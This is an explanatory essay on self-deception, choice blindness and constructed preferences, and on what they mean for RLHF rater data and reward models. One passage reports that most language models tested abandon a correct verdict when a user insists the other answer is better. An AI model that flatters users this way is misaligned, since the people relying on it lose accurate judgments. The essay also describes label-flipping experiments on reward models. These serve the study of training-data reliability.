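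People who did not know about the interviews gave an average of 57.8 percent, and those who expected to have to persuade someone gave 62.0 percent. So most of the overconfidence was there even when people expected no interview, and expecting one added about four points. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and would not have been without one unusually pessimistic member of the control group. But the gap was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, at 60.8 percent against 54.4.

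They also tested whether confidence made employers rate a candidate more highly. Before the interviews, a computer drew each candidate a coloured ball as a hint about the result. The colour was right three times out of four, so some people became more confident than others by pure luck. Each candidate then sat opposite an employer and said one sentence, giving the probability that they were in the top two. For every extra point of private confidence that came from luck, the employer's estimate rose by about 0.32 points. At that rate, the four points of added overconfidence would have raised the estimate by a little over one point.

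### Debaters on a random side

People can also come to believe a case that has nothing to do with their own merits. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions. The organisers announced a motion, assigned each team at random to argue for or against it, and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, debaters judged how likely it was that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area.

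| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that favour the motion | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Belief that the side in favour will win most of the other debates | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
| Gift to a charity that favours the motion, in nine steps | 0.1 steps (not significant) | 0.2 steps |

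Before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. The gap that later appeared between them remained after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and when the prize for a correct answer was raised from €5 to €50. The gap on the facts was about half as large among more experienced debaters, but they were just as biased about which side would win. The judges, most of whom had debating experience, predicted the bias fairly well, so the debaters probably could have known about it too.

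It is less clear why the debaters persuaded themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it happened because belief helps a speaker to persuade, as Trivers proposed, or as a by-product of preparing arguments. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other. This imbalance accounted for an estimated 14 percent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 percent of the gap in confidence, which supports the by-product view but leaves much of both gaps unexplained. Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side got slightly higher scores from the judges, as Trivers would expect, but the evidence for this was weak.

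If people mainly deceive themselves to hide nervous habits, they should do it less when nobody can see them. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their test performance when they expected to persuade others, looked for information in a way that brought them more good news, and became more persuasive as a result. These participants persuaded others in writing, and the effect on their confidence was about a third as large as in the face-to-face experiments in Munich, relative to the spread of answers in each study. This fits the idea that believing what you say helps to hide nerves, though the two studies differed in many other ways and the writers still persuaded themselves to some extent.

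*The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives some reason to doubt the strategic explanation. The researchers had students argue either their own position on a divisive issue or the opposite one, and paid them more if judges found them both convincing and sincere. Those who argued the opposite position moved towards it, and part of the change remained two to six weeks later. But students who seemed more sincere to the judges had not changed their minds more than the others. The study had 203 students, so it could have missed a modest link between seeming sincere and changing one's mind.

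### Memories of selfish choices

Experiments on generosity give direct evidence about how people see their own conduct. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues had people divide money between themselves and anonymous partners five times. They then asked participants without warning how much they had given on average, and paid them for accuracy. In most of the experiments, participants had said beforehand how much it would be fair to give.

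People who gave less than they considered fair remembered giving more than they had. Those who met their own standard remembered accurately on average, even if that standard was low. People who gave more than they thought fair did not remember giving less than they had, as they would have if they had forgotten the amounts and guessed from their idea of fairness. The bias disappeared when the researchers told other people to make the same selfish divisions, which gave them nothing to feel guilty about.

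This is good evidence of bias rather than ignorance, but it doesn't show that most people misremember. In one experiment, 143 of 604 people fell short of their own standard, and fewer than half of those 143 made any error. Saucet and Villeval (2019) found a different pattern in a similar game. Their participants remembered more of their generous choices than of their selfish ones, unless a computer had made the choices. When they got an amount wrong, they did not tend to err in their own favour.

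Nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade anyone, so the results suggest that people protect their opinion of themselves even without an audience. Trivers could reply that people benefit from having a flattering story ready before they need it, but then an experiment without an audience could not count against his theory.

### Reports of social motives

People might misremember what they gave and still know how generous they want to be. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, compared what people said they wanted with 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. The researchers described each choice with a simple formula:

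difference in value = s − αc

Here s is the amount the person could keep, c is the amount the charity could get, and α is how much she values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar for herself. If α is 0.5, she will keep $4 rather than give the charity $6, because 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, which is above zero. But she will give up $2 for the same gift, because 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is below zero. The researchers estimated her α from all 52 choices and compared it with her own account. They did the same for choices between two gift cards, where nobody's reputation was at stake. The correlations between reports and choices ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. They were about as high for 30 people who gave their reports before choosing, so participants were not simply remembering their choices.

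In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and colleagues extended this work to 2,191 people. Participants' reports again matched their choices closely. The reports were more accurate than observers' guesses and changed appropriately after the researchers shifted participants' social preferences. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misreport how much they cared about others.

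Reports can be accurate and still biased, because a correlation mainly shows whether people are in the right order. If three people with α values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 report 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is a perfect 1, although all three have exaggerated their generosity. Their reports correctly show which of them cares most about charity, but not how much money each would give up.

### Does the hypothesis need a modular mind?

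The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1983 book made the idea of mental modules famous, reviewed *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* for the London Review of Books and found its arguments "thoroughly unconvincing". Fodor's modules are systems such as early vision, which work automatically and cannot use most of what the person knows. He thought reasoning and deciding do not work this way, because a person can draw on almost anything she knows when doing them. He rejected the inference that an evolved mind must consist almost entirely of modules, and the further conclusion that there is no self.

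In *Modularity in cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban had already complained that critics hold modern theories to Fodor's old definition. They define a module more broadly, as any mechanism that specialises in a particular function. This broader definition makes it easier to believe the mind is modular, but it weakens the argument for the press-secretary hypothesis, because specialised mechanisms could share all their information. Kurzban needs the more specific claim that embarrassing information often fails to reach the part of the mind that speaks.

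None of the experiments on persuasion or generosity shows that the part of the mind that speaks tries to make the person look good. A debater who thinks mostly about her own side's arguments would become biased even if a single system did all her thinking and talking. Fodor could also be right about the mind as a whole even if people describe themselves too favourably.

### Could any result count against it?

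Critics can fairly complain that stories about hidden motives are too easy to invent. A man who gives to charity in public can be accused of showing off, and if he gives in secret, he can be accused of hoping that someone will find out. If he admits to a selfish motive, he can be accused of trying to seem honest. Observers also have their own biases. *People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own* (Law, Wylie and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference when people judged themselves and others separately, but not when they judged both together. When a donor and an onlooker disagree about why the donor gave, the onlooker may be wrong.

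The best reply is that some of the predictions could have failed. Interview candidates might have been no more confident than other people, and people who gave more than they thought fair might have remembered giving less. The results are strong evidence that people are sometimes biased in their own favour. They are much weaker evidence that the bias evolved for persuasion, because people could instead learn it as children, when they find that a good excuse gets them out of trouble.

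A flattering account may also be true but incomplete. A man might visit his grandmother because he loves her and also because he hopes to inherit her house. If he mentions only love, what he says is still true. To show that he has misdescribed himself, researchers would have to measure how much each motive matters to him, as Carlson and colleagues did with money and charity.

### Reasons to be accurate

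Speakers also have reasons to be accurate. Listeners remember who has misled them, and if they expect everyone to exaggerate, exaggerating gains a speaker little. Kurzban and Aktipis allow for this when they say that a self-description has to be plausible. But speakers who believe their own exaggerations have some protection, because people tend to forgive a mistake more readily than a lie.

People do admit to unflattering motives when they have little to lose. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes a survey of 568 people who had played a game in which they could contribute money to a group. When asked to choose the description that fitted them best, 54 percent picked a selfish motive and 6 percent a competitive one. Selfishness may be less embarrassing in a game about money than in family life, so this doesn't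 refute the evidence of bias. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always say whatever makes them look best.

What a person says she wants can have consequences for her when the listener is going to act on it. A diner who tells her friends that she loves salad may impress them without having to eat one, but if she tells the waiter that she wants one, she will get salad for dinner. In the experiments, the debaters' bias cost them an average of only about €2 in expected winnings when the prize was €50, compared with the judges' answers to the same questions. People may describe their wants more accurately when they have to live with the result, but these experiments did not test that.

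## Do people notice when they are credited with a choice they did not make?

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell whether shoppers had thought of their reasons before or after choosing the stockings. In 2005 the Swedish researchers Petter Johansson and Lars Hall avoided this problem by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues offered the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which many people cited but they believed nobody was carrying on.

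In choice blindness, a person fails to report that someone has secretly swapped her choice, and often gives reasons for choosing the option she had rejected. Researchers still disagree about how often she also fails to notice the swap.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick:

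1. He holds up two cards with a face on each. Behind each card he has hidden a second one, which shows the opposite face.
2. The participant points to the face she finds more attractive.
3. He lays the cards face down and slides the hidden card across to her, while his sleeve covers the card she pointed at.
4. She picks up the card, now looking at the face she rejected, and explains why she chose it.

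The experimenter fumbled the trick with two participants, which left 118 people and 354 swaps. The researchers counted any sign that something seemed wrong as a report, but participants reported only 46 swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who now claimed to have noticed something pick out the suspicious pictures. Including these late reports, and some that were probably guesses, the total was at most 26 percent.

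Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Those with unlimited time reported more swaps, but never more than 27 percent of them, even when the two faces looked quite different. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have noticed if someone had tried such a trick on them.

Independent raters found people's explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional after a swap as after a normal choice. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which cannot have been the reason for the choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde said she liked the dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn on the card. Many were too general to fit one face better than the other.

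Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this similarity, that people make up their reasons for normal choices too, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Someone who fails to notice the swap can look at the card and say what she likes about it, whether or not she had good reasons for her original choice. When Morris and colleagues asked people what had mattered to them in choosing homes, the answers matched the choices well.

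### Jam, morals and votes

In 2010 the same group tested tastes and smells instead of faces. At a supermarket stall, 180 shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favourite and were then asked to sample it again. The containers had a compartment at each end, so the researchers could turn them over and serve the rejected product. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

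In 2012, 160 people filled in a survey on moral questions. A hidden patch of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that an action was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of the reversals, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

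The group also altered people's answers to a political survey before the 2010 Swedish election, so that they looked closer to the opposing side's. People detected no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent accepted the resulting overall political score. By the end, 48 percent were open to voting for the other coalition, whereas polls had put the figure at 10 percent at most. But the 48 percent includes people who were undecided from the start, and only about one in ten switched sides.

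Vogel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, supervised by Johansson and Hall, lists about 60 studies of choice blindness. One of them, *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to investments and pensions. The strength of the effect varies. When children chose between brands of chocolate they already knew, they detected about 85 percent of the swaps.

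### Later choices

An accepted swap can influence people's later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same faces a second time. After a swap, people picked the face they had first rejected more often than they otherwise would have, and rated it more attractive. Vogel found a similar effect among 57 people in a brain scanner, whose choices were 25 percent less consistent after an undetected swap than after a normal trial. In a 2018 study of political attitudes, the change lasted at least a week.

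Comparing undetected swaps with normal trials tends to exaggerate the effect, because people miss more swaps when they are unsure of their choice, and they would probably change their minds about such choices more often even without a swap. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found no reliable change after ordinary swaps in an experiment with 80 people.

It is also unclear whether people come to like the option they are wrongly credited with choosing or just stick to what they think they decided. Vogel describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose a flatmate from photographs. Pairs who accepted a swap tended to repeat the false choice when they decided together again, but when they chose separately, each person's own preferences had not changed. They seem to have been keeping to their agreement rather than coming to like the other flatmate.

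### Noticing and keeping quiet

These experiments mostly count a swap as undetected if the person does not mention it. In 2006 the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that people might notice and say nothing. A participant might think she had pointed at the wrong card, or not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up, and many participants did seem astonished when they learned about the trick. Still, someone too polite to object during an experiment may also not admit afterwards that they noticed the swap.

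*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which researchers in Tübingen, Germany, looked for a sign of noticing that did not depend on speech. They measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the other, 23 people chose between women's faces. Everyone made 30 choices on a computer, which then showed the picture they had chosen, except in eight cases when it showed the other one. People looked at the picture for five seconds and then explained aloud why they had chosen it. At the end, the researchers revealed that some pictures had been swapped and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

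| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that they picked out later | 83% (115 of 138) | 29% (20 of 68) |
| Reported swaps that they picked out later | 86% | 53% |
| Unswapped pairs that they picked out by mistake | 3% | 9% |

In the photograph experiment, people had evidently noticed most of the swaps they did not report at the time. Before revealing anything, the researchers asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed special, and 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps. Ten people had not reported any swaps during the task, but they later identified, on average, nearly seven of their eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons to suit the wrong picture. These eight knew they had not chosen that picture, so they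 were not confabulating in the usual sense.

The results for faces are harder to interpret, and faces are closer to what Johansson and colleagues used. People later picked out only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported. But they also failed to pick out about half of the swaps they had reported, so the memory test must have missed some that they had noticed silently. If people pick out silently noticed swaps as often as reported ones (53 percent), and unnoticed swaps as often as unswapped pairs (9 percent), then they noticed a little under half of the face swaps they did not report. This rough estimate could be too low, because reported swaps may have been more memorable than silently noticed ones. It could also be too high, because some people may have worked out which pairs must have been swapped only after they learned of the trick.

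In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap than after a normal choice, whether or not they reported the swap. The Tübingen researchers call their results conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them, but the pupil data alone are less conclusive. Only 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second gave usable recordings. The researchers also sorted the swaps after the fact, by whether people had reported them or picked them out later, which left some groups very small. In the first experiment, only 16 recordings from 11 people were of swaps they neither reported nor picked out, and their pupils were not reliably wider after those. With so few recordings, finding no difference between reported and unreported swaps is weak evidence that there is none.

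Pupils also widen with mental effort, and a person might find it harder to explain choosing a face she likes less, even if she doesn't know why it is harder. Pärnamets compared people's pupils and eye movements on swaps they did and did not detect in *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time* (2015), and published another pupil study with Johansson, Hall and others in 2023. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, pupils in the 2023 study were wider after unreported swaps than after normal choices, and wider still after reported ones. Pärnamets and his colleagues attribute the first difference to effort rather than awareness. Vogel describes that difference as very small and counts the study as evidence against silent noticing. Both descriptions could be right, since a small difference can be statistically reliable. But the 2023 study had no memory test, so it can't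 show how many of the people who said nothing knew about the swap.

### Doubting the experimenter

If people keep quiet because they trust or respect the experimenter, they should speak up more when the experimenter seems incompetent. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in Chile and online in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and gave their reasons by clicking buttons, one of which said "I chose the other card". Halfway through, a fake Windows error appeared for two thirds of the students, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted either confident or clearly incompetent.

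On the next swap, 44 percent of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the button, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one and 13 percent of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant. In a second experiment with 41 students, the actor pretended to be another participant and praised or criticised the laboratory in the waiting room. None of the students who had heard praise reported the first swap, but a quarter of those who had heard criticism did. The third experiment tested 442 people online and varied only the welcome message. The effect on the first swap was again in the expected direction, but weak, and it soon disappeared.

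Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a vague sense that something is wrong, which they report only if it is strong enough. A weaker feeling will be enough for people who expect mistakes or see little harm in objecting. The researchers think their actor mainly changed people's expectations, but they cannot rule out that the actor made objecting seem less harmful. In the second and third experiments, people who had reason to doubt the researchers also objected slightly more often when nothing had been swapped, which suggests that they had become readier to object, not just better at spotting swaps.

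Other evidence suggests that politeness does not fully explain why people stay silent about a swap. Most studies have found that people who care more about making a good impression, or who comply more readily with requests, are no more likely to accept a swap. A 2024 study by Anna Remington and colleagues compared autistic and non-autistic people. If people stay silent because of social pressure, and autistic people feel less of it, autistic people should report more swaps. According to Vogel, they did not, although the swaps they accepted had less effect on their later preferences. This is only indirect evidence, because autistic people vary widely in how they respond to social pressure, and someone can keep quiet because she blames her own memory.

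### Telling people about the swaps

The simplest way to remove the pressure to keep quiet is to tell people to look for swaps. Vogel did this with half of 200 people who chose between faces online. Participants could reject a result by clicking "I actually preferred the other face". People who knew nothing about the swaps missed 58 percent of them, while those told to look for them missed 24 percent. The second group had no reason to keep quiet, so they probably did not notice the swaps they missed, or noticed something but were not sure enough to click. The instructions may have reduced the misses by making people more attentive, more willing to object, or both.

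Vogel and colleagues got people to reject faces they had chosen. Participants moved a mouse cursor to the face they preferred, which the computer had by then covered with the back of a playing card. On ordinary swaps, the cursor went where they intended but the wrong face appeared, and they accepted it 77 percent of the time. On other trials, the computer pushed the cursor towards the wrong card but then showed the face they wanted. They rejected that face 59 percent of the time, with an average confidence rating of 6.4 out of 7.

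Reluctance to object cannot explain this result, because people rejected faces they had in fact chosen. They seem to have worked out what they had chosen partly from where the cursor went, as an onlooker would. This inference was reasonable, since a cursor that lands on the wrong card normally produces the wrong face, but someone who clearly remembered the face she wanted would not have needed it. The false rejections also affected later choices. When people saw the same pair again, their odds of choosing the face they had originally preferred were about 2.6 times lower, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 6.

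### Ignorance, indifference or reluctance

Choice blindness is weak evidence that people don't know what they prefer. A participant can forget which of two strangers' faces she pointed at and still pick the same one if shown both again. Vogel notes that people's choices are very consistent when nobody has tampered with them. But people often don't remember their choices securely, particularly when the options are unfamiliar and they have no reason to remember. They can remember more with help. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, people detected 80 percent of swaps after an interview designed to draw out how they had chosen, against 33 percent without one.

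Indifference probably explains many accepted swaps. In both Tübingen experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choice, and some said the pictures were too similar to matter. Someone who slightly prefers one face loses almost nothing if she gets the other, and she may know this. Johansson and colleagues found that people detected no more swaps when the faces looked less alike, but two women can look very different and be equally attractive. Indifference less convincingly explains the moral survey, where people argued for the opposite of what they had just said, although some of them may have had no firm opinion.

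When a computer shows people an obviously wrong picture, much of their silence comes from reluctance to object. That reluctance probably explains less of the silence in the original card trick, where people watched the experimenter hand them what looked like their own choice and so had good reason to doubt their memory. The Tübingen researchers expect that some people in card-trick experiments also notice the switch without saying so, but they did not run such an experiment.

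The experiments do show that people can fluently and confidently explain a choice with reasons that had nothing to do with it. Suppose the assistant mixes up its records and tells the woman she asked for historical novels when she asked for crime novels. If she goes along with this, or even says what she likes about historical novels, the assistant has learned little about her taste. She may have forgotten, not mind, or think the mistake too small to correct. A rater who compares chatbot answers could let a wrongly recorded verdict pass for the same reasons. The assistant would learn more by offering the woman one novel of each kind and letting her choose again.

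## What do AI systems learn from preferences that people form as they are asked?

A rater who compares two chatbot answers has usually seen neither before, so she may form a preference between them only when asked for one. That preference can be sincere and sensible, but it may depend on how the company asked the question, and the company's records usually show only which answer she picked.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

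The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

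They expected people who chose between the bets to think mainly about the odds. They expected people who had to name a price to start from the amount they could win and lower it too little to allow for the risk. Someone might start at $16 for the long shot and come down to $6, but hardly lower the $4 for the safe bet. She would put a higher price on the long shot even though she would choose the safe bet.

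In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices between such bets, and about an hour later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 73 percent of the students later put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few made the opposite switch, so carelessness can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't either, because students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others. When 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, 11 still made the predicted switch at least once.

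Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times, but valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through some trades. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he liked better, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then own neither bet and be 149 points poorer, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem, but he didn't think the long shot was worth less than 400 points or that he would be happier playing it.

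Economists later repeated the experiments, hoping to discredit them, but found the same reversals. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports that researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions often have no master list of preferences to consult, so they work out an answer from whatever the question brings to mind.

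But a constructed preference isn't necessarily random. The student gave much the same answer each time he heard the same question, and contradicted himself only when the type of question changed.

### Answers without opinions

Some people answer questions they have no opinion about. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 he described interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

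One question was about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. People's answers in the first and second interviews predicted their answers in the third equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better than their first answers did. Converse inferred that a minority had perfectly stable opinions on this question and that everyone else answered more or less at random. His explanation fitted the other questions less well.

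*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* used the same interviews to argue against him, because a person's answers can vary over time even if she has a real attitude. A voter who slightly favours public housing might say yes one year and no two years later, after reading about a badly run estate. Someone with no view at all could give the same two answers, so it's hard to tell the two people apart by asking one question a few times.

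### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

In the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the higher-scoring of two answers about 73 percent of the time when the scores differ by one point, and about 88 percent of the time when they differ by two.

For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88 percent, and about 2.1 if it was 12 percent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty.

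Developers who use the formula in this way assume that each answer to a prompt has a single score, which doesn't depend on how or when they ask. They also assume that preferences are never circular. If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, A must score two points more than C. So if people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C equally often, they should prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. The formula treats any remaining inconsistency as chance.

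The student's preferences don't fit, because his choices imply a higher score for the safe bet and his prices imply a higher score for the long shot. If a developer pooled equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best-fitting scores would be equal, and the model would represent him as indifferent between the two bets even though he had clear views about them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions that would justify reducing preferences to a single number hold in practice. People's preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes circular and have many dimensions.

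Most companies ask only for comparisons, so contradictions between formats would never show up in their data. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) looked for them by having 33 graduate students rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compare the same answers in pairs. A student's ratings and comparisons gave the same result (A, B or no preference) only 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when both compared pairs (59 percent). But most of the mismatches were mild, and students favoured opposite answers under the two methods in only 12 percent of cases.

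### Raters whose verdicts were swapped

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the choice blindness method on people doing RLHF work. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of these choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

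One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant picked the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, she saw the other, which described Lucifer himself as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. She praised it as specific and accurate, citing the claim about brightness.

Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that they had not chosen that answer. Some people probably noticed and kept quiet, as in the experiments with photographs. Nine participants who had not objected to any swaps described them in a questionnaire at the end, and some of the reasons people gave fitted the answer they had originally picked. Wu replies that this makes no difference to a company, because it records only the labels.

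That is true, but a company normally records the answer the rater clicked on, and nobody swaps it afterwards. The experiment shows that asking raters to justify their choices would be a poor way to catch recording errors, but it doesn't show that their original choices were unreliable. The participants also agreed with the labels already in the dataset on only 56 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent, and this result is more worrying for RLHF.

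Replacing raters with language models would not necessarily help. Wu tested fifteen models, all weaker than the best available in late 2026. When Wu calmly told them they had picked the answer they had rejected, nine almost always corrected this false claim. But when Wu correctly named their choice and then insisted that the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its verdict about 91 percent of the time.

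### How many wrong labels does it take?

Wu then flipped labels in a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. Wu measured how strongly each model had learned the preferences by the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Flipping 16 percent of the labels halved this gap in a small model with 86 million parameters. Halving the gap in a larger model with 2 billion parameters required flipping 33 percent.

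Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the small model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The gap can shrink this much without affecting accuracy. Suppose people prefer A to B 88 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of two points. If someone flips one label in five at random, A will win 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 12 = 73 percent of the recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of one point. A still has the higher score, so the model still counts as right about this pair.

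A developer could widen a smaller gap by doubling all the scores, which would leave their order unchanged. Changes in the order do more damage. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the small model reversed its ranking of 11 percent of test pairs, even though its overall accuracy was almost the same. The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped 30 percent of the labels, all from the closest pairs, both models learned almost nothing useful. Flipping the same number on the clearest pairs did much less harm. Raters are most likely to be unsure of their preferences when the answers are close, so their mistakes may be concentrated in the pairs where wrong labels do the most harm.

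Wu chose what share of the labels would be wrong, so these experiments show the effect of a given share but don't measure what share of real labels is wrong.

### Four kinds of answer from a rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argue that AI developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. In a public dataset of ratings, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types:

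| Type | What lies behind the ratings | Example | Cases | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Discard the ratings or give them less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
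| Measurement artifact | Carelessness or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still unsettled | Agreement with a claim about leaders of insurrections, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These numbers cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't imply that genuine preferences are rare. The classification also relied on judgement, because nobody knows what the rater was thinking when she gave a greeting 10 points and later 100.

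To tell the types apart in future, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A developer can check whether a rater gives similar answers at different times, with different wording, in a different order, and on different items that involve the same value. But two raters can both pass while interpreting a word differently, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting.

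The researchers applied the wording test to a second dataset, in which 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were. In each of three pairs, the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

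The less consistent half of the raters were also more lenient, giving harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of this filtering. If both halves gave equally many ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

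The verdicts that remain after filtering may not be better, either. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the scale. Filtering could also remove people who see good arguments on both sides. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering produces better reward models. They found no personal characteristic that predicted which raters would be inconsistent.

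### Changing the rater or the question

Developers can influence the preferences people express without changing what those people care about. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues showed this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple computer game in which a vehicle collects coins and tries to reach a goal. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, then compared short stretches of play. One stretch might collect more points immediately, while the other might make better moves towards the 50-point goal.

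Researchers trained some participants to judge paths by the points collected and others to judge them by the quality of the decisions. Both groups' preferences moved towards the method they had learned. In another experiment, they changed only the question. Some participants saw "Which path do you prefer?", and others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". These changes had small effects, and only the question about immediate outcomes made a statistically significant difference. Each group in the two experiments had only nine or ten people.

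A person who answers a different question has not necessarily changed her mind. Participants who were asked the vaguer question had to decide for themselves what "prefer" meant, while the other questions specified a meaning. The researchers see an opportunity for developers to teach raters to answer in the way the algorithm assumes. It also means that part of what a reward model learns comes from the people who wrote the instructions.

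A rater's state of mind might have a similar influence. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that stress or distress changes which answers raters reward. They outline a plan for testing this hypothesis but have no data yet. They note that most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns labelling harmful content, not comparing chatbot answers.

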